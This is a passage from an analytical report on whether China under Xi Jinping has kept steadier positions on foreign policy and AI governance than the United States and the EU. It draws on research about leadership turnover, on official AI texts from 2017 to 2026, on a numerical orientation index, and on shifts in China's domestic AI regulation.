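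The studies give no reason to expect China to have been either unsteady or unusually steady in the period so far. In the example, both countries have the same 5% risk in an ordinary year, but the research on handovers doesn't show whether the real risk is higher or lower under a leader like Xi than under an American president in mid-term.

The comparison with China assumes that each American election puts US commitments at serious risk. Research on alliances weakens that assumption, because over most of the twentieth century it wasn't true of democracies on average. If American elections carry little risk, Xi's long tenure loses most of its advantage.

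The studies also suggest that China's foreign policy could change under Xi's successor, but this warning is weaker than it first appears because many nondemocracies in the data are very different from China. A colonel who overthrows a king brings in new supporters, while Xi's successor would presumably come from the same party. If that person kept the same supporters, the theory would predict continuity. Change is more likely if power in Beijing now rests on personal ties to Xi, because a successor can't inherit those.

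### Swings within one leader's time in office

Other research measures how erratic a country's behaviour is without examining handovers. In *Volatile States in International Politics* (2023), Eleonora Mattiacci defines volatility as shifts towards both more cooperation and more conflict that look inconsistent to observers. *Roundtable Review 16-2* (Allen, Carter and colleagues, 2024) discusses the book's method and results at length.

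Mattiacci began with records of friendly and hostile acts by one country towards another, for 36 pairs of international rivals between 1948 and 1992. A statistical procedure then identified the regular patterns in each series, such as a steady escalation or a repeating cycle. Mattiacci removed those patterns and measured how widely the remaining behaviour varied:

**Volatility = variance of (actual behaviour − behaviour expected from the pattern)**

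This is close to what *predictability* means here. A country that grew steadily more hostile would change a great deal but score low on volatility, because its behavior would be easy to predict.

The main finding is that volatility requires two conditions. A country must have enough power relative to its rival to have a real choice of policies, and domestic groups that want different things must be able to influence that choice. *Volatile States in International Politics* (2024), a review with the same title as the book, reports that neither condition had an effect alone. Mattiacci's own summary in CIPS's *Turbulent Times* also emphasizes the combination of superior power and competing interests.

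This is probably the best statistical support available for the claim about China. Under the theory, the United States should be volatile because it has great power and bitterly opposed parties that take turns in office. China also has great power, but no rival party can enter government.

The support is weaker than it looks because of how Mattiacci measured competing interests. The index measures whether different groups can gain power, whether they want different things and whether the electoral system is proportional. A one-party state will score low almost automatically. A quarrel between China's army, its internet regulator and its industry ministry could pull policy in several directions without affecting the score. Roseanne McManus, a contributor to the roundtable, criticizes the index more generally as a rough measure that misses many nuances of domestic politics.

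There are other reasons for caution. The 36 pairs were among the most conflict-prone rivals, and Lisa Langdon Koch points out in the same roundtable that results from such countries may not apply to others. The data also end in 1992, when China was far weaker than it is now. A country tended to become volatile when its rival was volatile, and this effect was larger than that of any domestic political factor. If that holds for China and the United States, erratic US policy could make China's policy more erratic too, however long Xi stays in power.

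Mattiacci's historical case follows France from divided government to strong personal leadership. Between 1954 and 1966, France repeatedly changed its position on decolonisation, the Suez Canal and the American-led NATO alliance. The governments of the Fourth Republic were notoriously unstable. French policy towards the United States stabilised only in 1962, after President Charles de Gaulle had consolidated control over foreign policy and competing groups had lost much of their influence.

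So a dominant leader can make a country's policy steadier, as de Gaulle did in France. But under him France steadily obstructed the Americans as it sought closer ties with the Soviet Union, China and Cuba. The reviewer suspects that American officials came to miss the earlier indecision, and suggests that a volatile ally may be better than a consistently unhelpful one. De Gaulle was also an elected leader in a democracy, so the case doesn't show how concentrated authority affects policy in a one-party state.

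McManus describes how concentrated authority could instead make foreign policy less consistent. Mattiacci attributes inconsistency to several actors competing for control of policy. A single erratic leader could also cause it, and the shifts might be larger because nobody else could restrain the leader. Mattiacci tried to rule out explanations based on individual leaders by controlling for their gender and combat experience, but neither reveals much about a person's judgment.

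Outsiders can also anticipate shifts in foreign policy caused by domestic competition better than those caused by one leader changing his mind. Mattiacci thinks the first kind is somewhat predictable, because anyone who understands a country's politics can tell when its policy is likely to be volatile, even if they can't foresee each shift. American politics is easy to follow in this way.

Some writers think this kind of volatility now dominates world politics. In a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article summarised by De Martino (2026), two writers argue that the decisions of great powers increasingly depend on the whims of individual leaders, unconstrained by institutions. This is an argument about current events rather than a statistical result, and it doesn't separate democracies clearly from dictatorships, because a president who ignores his own institutions can be as erratic as an autocrat.

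So the research on single leaders gives no reliable estimate of *w* for Xi.

### Polarisation and the American exception

A reader in 2026 may find it hard to believe that American foreign policy is stable. When Leeds and Mattes's book came out, Leeds told Rice University that Brexit and some of Trump's foreign policy changes might be exceptions to the historical pattern, and that it would be interesting to see whether the pattern changed over the next hundred years. The book's data end in 2018, so they cover only the first of the three American handovers since Xi took power, the one from Obama to Trump.

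The result may not hold in highly polarised democracies, because it depends on voters in the middle pulling each new leader back towards moderate policies. Mattes warned in 2023 that a sufficiently polarised electorate has no such voters left. Successive winning coalitions may then barely overlap. The political scientist Rachel Myrick argues more broadly, in *Polarization and International Politics* (2025), that extreme polarisation undermines the advantages that scholars have long credited to democracies, including stable foreign policies and reliability as allies.

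There is already some evidence of larger swings. *Stability or Change?*, a study in the University of Gothenburg's archive, compares American votes in the UN General Assembly with those of 169 other states from 2009 to 2024. Agreement with the United States fell under Trump and rose again under Biden, both among America's Western allies and among other countries.

The claim about China would predict this pattern, which appears in the area of foreign policy where democracies had looked surprisingly steady. But the study covers only three presidents, and it measures agreement between two countries, which can also fall because the other country has changed. Its author recommends that future work account for political changes in the other states. The study also doesn't compare the United States with China, so it can't show that a country without elections would have done better over the same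 years.

Even this kind of swing can leave much of foreign policy unchanged. In 2023, Mattes listed Trump's withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement, the Iran nuclear deal, the Open Skies agreement and the World Health Organization, but also noted that Biden continued Trump's trade war with China and completed the withdrawal from Afghanistan that Trump had begun. Biden's sharpest break with Trump, over Russia, was due in large part to the invasion of Ukraine. A leader who had stayed in office would also have had to respond to the invasion, so it would be unfair to blame the break on elections.

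An interview with Mattes before the 2024 election also offers a small test of how predictable American foreign policy is. Mattes warned that international relations scholars "are not great at predictions" but expected quite a bit of continuity on China whoever won, because China was the main challenger, and continuity on trade, because the candidates were competing for the same voters. Mattes thought Ukraine had more reason to worry, although its supporters in Congress might limit the damage.

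The trade forecast did badly. In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country, far beyond anything in Biden's policy or Trump's first term. The China forecast is harder to score. Trump still treated China as the main competitor, but he first raised tariffs on Chinese goods above 100% and then, a year later, went to Beijing and agreed to talks on AI. Someone who relied on the averages would have expected the rivalry to continue but misjudged much of how Washington handled it. The campaign, in which Trump repeatedly promised large tariffs, might have been a better guide.

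## What China and the United States have said about AI governance since 2017

China's official texts, unlike cross-national averages, can show whether its positions on AI have held steady. The main ones are the State Council's AI development plan of July 2017, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, and Xi's speeches in Shanghai in July 2026 and Shenzhen in November 2026.

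Unlike the other statements covered here, the 2017 plan was meant for a domestic audience. The State Council wrote it for Chinese ministries and companies. It set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, according to the full English translation in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy* lists the plan's four basic principles: aim for breakthroughs, use the socialist system to concentrate resources on major projects, leave commercial development mainly to the market, and promote open source. The State Council wrote little about diplomacy beyond a promise to take an active part in global AI governance and to study shared problems such as safety supervision.

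There is hardly any Chinese position from 2017 to check later texts against, so a useful comparison of China's diplomacy has to start in 2023. That leaves a record of about three years.

### Seven questions compared

Xi announced the 2023 Initiative in a speech to the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme (Akin Gump, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The table compares the Initiative and the 2025 plan with Xi's speeches and the American record.

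| Question | China in 2023 and 2025 | Xi in 2026 | United States since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UN's role | Supported UN talks on creating an AI institution, and later called the UN the main channel | The UN has an "important role" | Led a UN resolution in 2024, but opposes global regulation under Trump |
| Sovereignty | Respect for sovereignty and an equal right to develop AI | Respect for each country's culture | American leadership, working mainly with allies |
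| Development aid | General promises of help | 5,000 training places, centres with six regional groups, weather warnings for 30 countries | Under Trump, mainly exports of American AI |
| Human control | AI must always stay under human control | The same | Biden accepted it for nuclear weapons, and Trump for major military action |
| Frontier AI risk | Testing according to level of risk | Early warning, emergency response and preventing "loss of control" | Biden ordered developers to report safety tests, and Trump revoked the order |
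| Export controls | Against "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries | Against "overstretching" national security | Chip controls under both parties, with frequent changes of detail |
| Verification | No way for countries to check on each other | None | None |

### What stayed

China's wording on human control has changed least. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Xi told the World AI Conference much the same thing in July 2026 (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He repeated it to Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, according to the official readout in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

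China has also kept objecting to American restrictions, though in different words. In 2023 it opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries", quoted in IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In July 2026, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The Associated Press reported in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) that Xi was reiterating China's objections.

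China's opposition to export controls is a real and fairly specific position, but China has never had a reason to drop it, because American chip controls hurt Chinese companies in 2023 and still hurt them in 2026. China is also less opposed to export controls in general than its speeches suggest. Emmie Hine notes in an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs that Beijing agreed to relax its own restrictions on rare earth exports in the 2025 trade deal that let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again.

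Support for open source is the best example of a position that China kept despite a reason to drop it. It was one of the four principles in 2017, and in July 2026 Xi urged countries to encourage it. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says Chinese companies have good reason to keep their best models closed and charge for access, because training them has become so expensive. Schaefer adds that powerful open models are also more dangerous to release, but thinks Xi has kept supporting open source partly because it could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

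Even this position may not last. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the collection, mentions media reports that China may restrict foreign access to its open models. If it does, China will have reversed one of its oldest positions on AI without a change of leader.

### What China added

The largest addition to China's position is on safety. In 2023 China called for testing and assessment based on levels of risk, according to the Global Times, a state newspaper. In July 2026, Xi called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for constantly improving measures "to forestall loss of control". Arcesati says this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi had used the term at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general.

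In the DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links the new emphasis on safety to the progress of China's models. When Chinese models lagged, leaders tended to mention safety at the end of a speech or in a catch-all sentence. Now that the models are close to the frontier, leaders give it more prominence.

The change came even though safety rules for frontier models now cost Chinese companies more than they did in 2023. One self-interested reason Lu gives is that foreign governments and customers will want reassurance before they adopt Chinese AI. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and points out that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

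It's also unclear what Xi means by control. Arcesati explains that in Chinese policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, defined it broadly to include preserving human judgment and power. Many Western safety researchers have a quite different fear, that a superintelligent system might escape human control.

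The idea was newer for Xi than for the Chinese government. In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that misuse or loss of control of AI could cause catastrophic harm (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). Six months later, China didn't join the governments' statement at the next summit in Seoul. So China's support for joint statements on frontier safety has varied, with Xi in power throughout.

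China's offers of aid have become more specific. In its 2023 and 2025 texts, China promised support for developing countries without saying how much. In July 2026, Xi promised 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, and AI application centres with six regional organisations, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He also said China would enable 30 countries to use its AI weather-warning system.

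Xi's emphasis varies with the audience. On the day he discussed safety with Trump, he told the leaders of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific Rim economies, that the digital economy and AI were "the engines of innovation-driven growth" (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC*, 2026). A day earlier, he had invited business leaders to deepen cooperation on AI (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, noticed that this speech didn't directly mention export controls, Nvidia or the United States. He told the Associated Press that Xi still clearly wanted China to look like a better technology partner than Washington (Kurtenbach and Castillo, *China's Xi and other Asian leaders say Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade*, 2026). This is ordinary tact from a host and doesn't suggest a change of policy, but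 it makes any single speech a poor guide to China's priorities.

### What China dropped

The most important omission is China's support, in the 2023 Initiative, for discussions within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI. By July 2026, China had instead founded WAICO in Shanghai, outside the UN, and Xi spoke only of recognising the UN's "important role".

China can reasonably reply that WAICO is compatible with its support for the UN. It still backs the UN's dialogue and scientific panel on AI, and WAICO could help developing countries while the UN works on rules. But a reader of the Initiative in 2023 would have expected China to seek a new institution through the UN. Every text refers favorably to the UN, so those references alone don't reveal the change.

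Xi's Shanghai speech did not mention privacy or discrimination by ethnicity, belief or gender, all of which the 2023 Initiative covered. He didn't use the word "sovereignty" either, although he warned against eroding "the uniqueness of cultures of different countries". These omissions are weak evidence of a change in China's position, since a short speech can't include everything in a policy document. At about the same time, the internet regulator, the CAC, issued an initiative on AI agents with a section on respecting diverse governance models, according to Johanna Costigan in the DigiChina collection, so the idea behind sovereignty is still part of China's position.

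China's later diplomatic texts also omit the 2017 plan's ambition to lead the world, but China hasn't given up that ambition. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, quotes Xi urging China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. The 2025 action plan describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind" (English text in Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A foreign government that reads only the texts meant for foreigners will think China more generous than its instructions to its own officials suggest.

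### A numerical index of China's position

Reading texts side by side leaves a lot to the reader's judgment. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to put numbers on the comparison. They took 15 international documents and institutions on AI and scored how strongly each one emphasised certain principles. Each principle got 0, 0.5 or 1, and they combined five of the scores in an index:

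**Orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)**

Scores can range from −2 to +3. A positive score means that a text leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative score means that it leans towards rights and safety.

| Document or institution | Orientation |
|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 |
| China's 2023 Initiative | +1.5 |
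| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 |
| Bletchley Declaration | −1.0 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 |

At first sight, the scores support position continuity, since China's two entries are close together and far from the Western ones. Guey and colleagues also found that only these two of the 15 combined membership open to every state with a strong leaning towards sovereignty and development. The researchers read WAICO as an attempt to turn the 2023 declaration into an organisation.

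The half-point difference between the Initiative and WAICO is the smallest possible on the index. One coder scoring "openness" as 1 instead of 0.5 would produce it, and Guey and colleagues didn't formally test whether different coders would agree. So the scores are no reason to think that China moved further towards sovereignty between 2023 and 2025.

The index could also miss a real change. Because it subtracts one group of principles from the other, a text that put half a point more emphasis on both sovereignty and safety than an earlier one would get the same score. The index could therefore fail to show China's new interest in loss of control.

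Another difficulty is that the index scores texts rather than governments. China launched its Initiative, which scores +1.5, on October 18, 2023, and two weeks later it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which scores −1.0. The scores differ because China wrote the Initiative itself but negotiated the Declaration with governments that had different priorities, not because it changed its mind in between.

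Guey and colleagues coded WAICO from founding statements made before the organisation existed. They acknowledge that such statements tend to be broad and that an organisation can turn out differently. On a separate scale of how much working machinery each body had, such as a budget and voting rules, they gave WAICO only one point out of five. The index therefore measures what China announced about WAICO rather than what the organisation does.

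Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a state university with close links to Chinese policymaking. They declare no competing interests and published their data so that others can check the coding. Their affiliation matters less for the scores than for their interpretation of WAICO as a response to a real gap in existing institutions.

### The American record

American statements have changed much more sharply. In October 2023, Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration a few days later and led the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in March 2024, which China co-sponsored. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term.

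The following month, China signed the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, but the United States refused to. Britain also refused, although it had hosted the Bletchley summit 15 months earlier. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety", which Siddiqui and colleagues cite as an example of the new tone. In July 2025 the administration published an AI action plan titled *Winning the Race*.

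This is the pattern the claim about China predicts. A new president revoked his predecessor's policy, and the American position on international AI governance changed with it. But the Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, so outsiders had plenty of warning. The revocation was therefore a serious failure of position continuity but only a minor failure of predictability.

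The changes of autumn 2026 are harder to fit into that pattern:

- On September 14, Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.
- On September 24, Xi urged AI safeguards at a White House summit while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).
- On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force".
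- In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.
- On November 19, Trump promised at APEC to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, as the Associated Press reported in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026).
- On November 20, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

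Some of these statements are compatible, since a president can oppose international regulation and still want a human to approve a missile strike. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes Trump and Xi as taking contrasting approaches in Shenzhen, and on regulation they clearly did. Still, Trump's statements changed considerably in under ten weeks, from calling the danger a hoax to announcing limits on military AI as a major achievement of a trip to Asia.

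All of this happened within one presidency, so a change of president can't explain it. Congressional elections on November 3 may have had some influence, but they didn't replace the person making the statements. In the worked example, changes like these, made by a sitting leader, count toward *w*, not *q*. If Trump had been in power since 2012 and faced no more elections, the United States might well have been just as erratic. Part of the contrast people draw between American elections and Chinese stability comes from differences between Trump and Xi.

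### Continuity in competing with China

On another reading, American presidents have disagreed about how to govern AI but agreed on trying to beat China. Siddiqui and colleagues find three areas of continuity across Trump's first term, Biden's term and the start of Trump's second. All three administrations wanted the United States to shape international technical standards, restricted China's access to advanced chips, and were willing to talk to Beijing about a few important subjects. The chip controls began under Trump in 2020, and Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times.

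Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, also sees more in common between Biden and Trump than their styles suggest, because both wanted the United States to stay ahead. Biden's administration saw AI as a race with no visible end, in which a country could lead but not necessarily win, so it made sense to manage the risks along the way. Trump's administration thinks the race has a finish line and that safety matters mainly when it affects who wins. It still kept some government work on cybersecurity and on whether AI systems do what their developers intend, because failures there could threaten national security.

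There is a strong case that American aims have been continuous, but the case is weaker for the policies that foreign governments and companies deal with. Biden's Diffusion Rule would have limited exports of advanced chips to much of the world, but Trump's administration rescinded it before it took effect. The administration also barred Nvidia from selling the H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed it again a few months later. By November 2026, Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 under licence. That same month, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened controls again, including on Chinese customers who rent chips in overseas data centres, AsiaOne reports.

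A Chinese company planning a data centre needs to know which chips it can buy next year, and the answer has changed several times under Trump alone. Knowing that every American president wants to stay ahead of China would be little help. Bessent had spoken of differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, although he played them down after the summit.

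The argument that US policy has been continuous should therefore be discounted for the same reason as the argument about China's. If "AI should stay under human control" is too general for a partner to learn much from it, "America must win" is too.

### The European Union

The comparison so far uses American politics to represent democracy in general. The European Union is a useful second case because it has taken part in AI diplomacy throughout the same period and its members hold frequent elections.

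The EU's basic position has been much steadier than that of the United States. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and after negotiations it became law in August 2024. The Act places stricter duties on AI systems that pose greater risks, and this approach stayed in place through many changes of government in member states and a European election in June 2024. The EU also signed the Bletchley and Paris declarations.

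The EU has been less steady about when its rules would apply. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. It said this was because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, but it was also under pressure from industry and the American government.

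A company that had spent money preparing for August 2026 could fairly call this unreliable. But leadership turnover doesn't explain it, because Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission both when it proposed the Act and when it proposed the delay.

How the EU made the change also matters to a partner. The Commission published its proposal nine months before the deadline and needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, so outsiders could read it and lobby against it. Trump could revoke Biden's policy with a signature because it was an executive order, not a law. A law takes years to pass, which frustrates anyone who wants quick action on AI, but the same process makes it slow to undo.

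Europe's experience suggests that elections don't have to produce policy swings as large as America's. It doesn't show that the EU is steadier than China, whose record on the broadest principles is about as good. Nor does it show how Europe would behave in a military agreement, because the AI Act doesn't cover military uses.

### Are vague principles just easy to repeat?

China's consistency matters little if it only repeats what every government says. One test is whether a rival could have made the same statements. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents, collected in April 2024, and found at least moderate overlap on every major type of AI risk except privacy. For example, both countries' documents called for transparent and reliable systems.

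Guey and colleagues chose documents written mainly for domestic audiences, so the overlap between the Chinese and American texts reflects more than diplomatic politeness. That is good news for anyone who wants the two countries to talk, but it also means that steady support for transparency or reliability does little to distinguish China from the United States. They cite an earlier analysis of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that apparent agreement on a few principles hid wide disagreement about what those principles meant and how to apply them.

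Human control is China's steadiest position, but it does badly on this test. Biden accepted a version of it for nuclear weapons and Trump accepted one for major military operations, so it has also survived a change of American president. Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting contains only the general formula, not the military agreement that Bessent described. A government can repeat that formula for years without specifying which weapons it covers.

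The objection is weaker for open source and export controls. The United States couldn't sign China's complaint about "overstretching" national security without condemning its own chip policy, so the complaint is informative. A partner can infer from it that China will keep opposing American controls, though most people could have guessed that from China's interests. China's support for open source is more informative, because China had reasons to drop it and so far hasn't.

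China has changed its approach to a UN institution for AI. It has never proposed anything on verification, the subject that would matter most in a serious safety agreement. Xi's call for monitoring and early warning might eventually lead to something useful, but he didn't suggest that countries should be able to inspect each other's systems or check each other's reports. American officials haven't proposed mutual checks either.

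The vagueness of China's 2023 Initiative also distorts the comparison with the United States. Biden's executive order required certain companies to report specific test results, so the change was obvious when Trump revoked it. The Initiative imposed no such duty, and Xi could abandon most of its principles in practice without formally revoking it. A fair comparison would set Biden's order against China's binding domestic rules, and the Initiative against American speeches about safe and trustworthy AI.

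Most of China's diplomatic texts are therefore of little use for judging whether it keeps its word. Xi's July 2026 promise of aid is an exception, because other governments will be able to count the training places by the summer of 2031.

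## Shifts in China's domestic AI policy under one leader

China's domestic AI rules are a better test of its consistency than its speeches are, because companies have to obey the rules and outsiders can see when they change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) divides the country's AI policy since 2017 into four periods, all under Xi.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
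|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind and catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States in key areas | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | A crackdown on technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, then high youth unemployment | Looser rules to help companies catch up |
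| From early 2025 | Close to the frontier | Still weak | Unsettled |

After the 2017 plan, provinces and cities competed for AI companies with subsidies and research parks. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Regulators mostly left the companies alone, partly because leaders wanted to catch up and partly because the technology was so new that no one had written rules for it.

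Regulation became stricter in 2020, when regulators stopped, at the last minute, the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares. They later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. The internet regulator, the CAC, wrote rules for recommendation algorithms, which were showing hundreds of millions of people news that the party hadn't chosen. Chinese companies dominated facial recognition at the time, and leaders thought the industry could withstand strict rules.

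ChatGPT's release in November 2022 suggested that China's leaders had been too confident. The United States had restricted chip exports a month earlier, the property market was in crisis, and by June 2023 youth unemployment had reached 21.3%. The government relaxed its controls. Then in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and some controls returned. Provincial officials began screening DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its employees reportedly handed in their passports.

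Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel weak. They date clear changes in direction to 2020 and late 2022. China's domestic AI policy therefore changed direction about as often as the United States changed presidents, which it did twice between 2017 and 2025.

In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan also expected Beijing's next moves to be harder than ever to anticipate. In their account, technological confidence and economic growth had always risen and fallen together, so leaders had an obvious choice, but after DeepSeek, Chinese AI looked strong while the economy looked weak.

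Their own figures don't fit this explanation perfectly. Growth was healthy from 2017 to 2019, when regulation was light, and the crackdown began in the year growth fell to 2.3%, though a recovery was under way by the time regulators stopped Ant's listing. Leaders' technological confidence explains the policy shifts better than growth does. But analysts have only a few shifts to study and judge that confidence largely in hindsight, so a partner can't rely on the theory until it has made a successful prediction.

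### The generative AI rules of 2023

The loosening is easiest to follow in the rules for chatbots and other generative AI. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and output, which was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars held round tables and published suggested changes. Baidu, which had released a chatbot to invited users a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes.

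The final text, released in July, reflected many of those suggestions. It asked developers to take effective measures to improve their data rather than guarantee its quality, and it exempted systems not offered to the public. The rules were still burdensome, but companies could now see how to comply. Sheehan (2026) adds in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that the CAC reportedly became much more accommodating and offered to help companies meet the requirements.

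The July text also included an instruction to officials to attach equal importance to development and security. Sheehan tentatively believes the phrase began around 2014, when Xi wanted officials to take security more seriously. In 2023 it was meant to give development more weight, because security had dominated technology policy for three years. Since officials used the same slogan to support opposite changes in policy, its repetition does not show that policy was continuous.

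Outsiders at least had three months' notice of new rules, but a company that took the April draft literally would have prepared for the wrong ones. Something similar happened with AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reports that the CAC and four other agencies published a draft in December 2025 and a softer final version in April 2026. The draft required a human to take over when a user seemed suicidal, while the final version required "necessary intervention measures". Protections for children became stricter, however, with a complete ban on virtual partners for minors.

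The newsletter had expected regulators to drop the requirements that companies would struggle to meet, so an informed outsider foresaw this change. The change also casts some doubt on the idea that weakness explains the softening in 2023, because Chinese models were close to the frontier by 2026 and the regulators still softened their draft. Perhaps strict drafts are simply how the CAC opens a negotiation. Other agencies don't always soften their drafts, though. In the same month, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued rules on ethics reviews that were slightly tougher than their draft, which had required ethics committees only "where conditions permit".

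### A faster reversal: zero-COVID

China ended its zero-COVID policy in the same winter as it changed course on AI, but much more abruptly. For almost three years the government had tried to stamp out every outbreak with lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine, and Xi defended the policy at the party congress in October 2022. People protested against it in several cities in late November. On December 7, the health authorities dropped most of the restrictions, and within weeks the virus had spread through much of the population. Many forecasters had expected China to reopen the following spring at the earliest.

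Ending zero-COVID broke no promise to another country, and a new leader facing the same outbreaks might have done the same. But Xi had tied himself to zero-COVID far more closely than to any position on AI, and he still abandoned it within weeks, with no election or rival forcing him to. In the worked example's terms, even a leader with a decade in office and no successor in sight can have a high *w* once a policy becomes too damaging.

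### The postponed AI law

China's government has repeatedly promised a national AI law but has not yet produced one. The State Council's legislative plans for both 2023 and 2024 included the law. *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a client note from the law firm Akin Gump, said the government would send a draft to the legislature in 2024. AI Safety in China (2025) describes the wording more cautiously, as a statement that officials were preparing a draft to submit. The 2025 plan mentioned only "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI".

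Signals since then have pointed both ways:

- In March 2026 the head of the legislature's standing committee promised to step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026).
- In April, two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one of them on the ground that conditions were "not ripe". That month, scholars in Nanjing published a 13-page model law, the third such proposal from Chinese academics.
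- In May the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation. But the translation in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists 14 bills due that year and more than two dozen others in preparation, and none of them is an AI law.
- On November 3, an official of the planning agency promised again to speed up a comprehensive law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported. China still had no national AI law.

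Singer and Sheehan connect the original delay to the push for growth after 2022. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led the drafting of one of the model laws, argued in the Chinese press that the approach was evolving rather than stalling. In Zhang's view, legislative plans aren't rigid, and AI changes so fast that the government should start with small, targeted rules and amendments to existing laws. Later events partly support this view. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, as AI Safety in China reported, though the article mostly describes what the state will support.

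Zhang's argument is a good defence of the policy but not of the timetable. The government had not promised the law to any foreign partner, so the delay broke no international commitment. But if it had told a partner to expect a comprehensive AI law by the end of 2025, it would have missed that date, and the law still has not been passed.

### The Five-Year Plan and the new worry about jobs

In March 2026, China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The draft made a top national priority of "AI Plus", a drive to bring AI into 90% of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global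 tech volatility* (2026).

Chen (2026), however, in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". The number of times the plan mentions AI measures attention rather than enthusiasm, and the government can want AI used everywhere and still worry about its effects.

The clearest new worry is AI's effect on jobs. In early 2024, Sheehan asked roughly a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists to rank seven risks, and they put employment sixth. When he repeated the survey in early 2026, it came second, almost level with misinformation. The surveys were tiny and unscientific, but official documents changed in the same direction. The government's 2024 AI safety framework referred vaguely to AI "transforming traditional views on employment", while the September 2025 version predicted a significant decline in demand for traditional labour.

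Several people in China's policy community told Sheehan that a turning point came in Wuhan in 2024. A taxi company published an open letter accusing technology companies of taking drivers' livelihoods, and two weeks later one of Baidu's robotaxis hit a pedestrian. The pedestrian wasn't seriously hurt, but the argument about jobs spread across Chinese social media.

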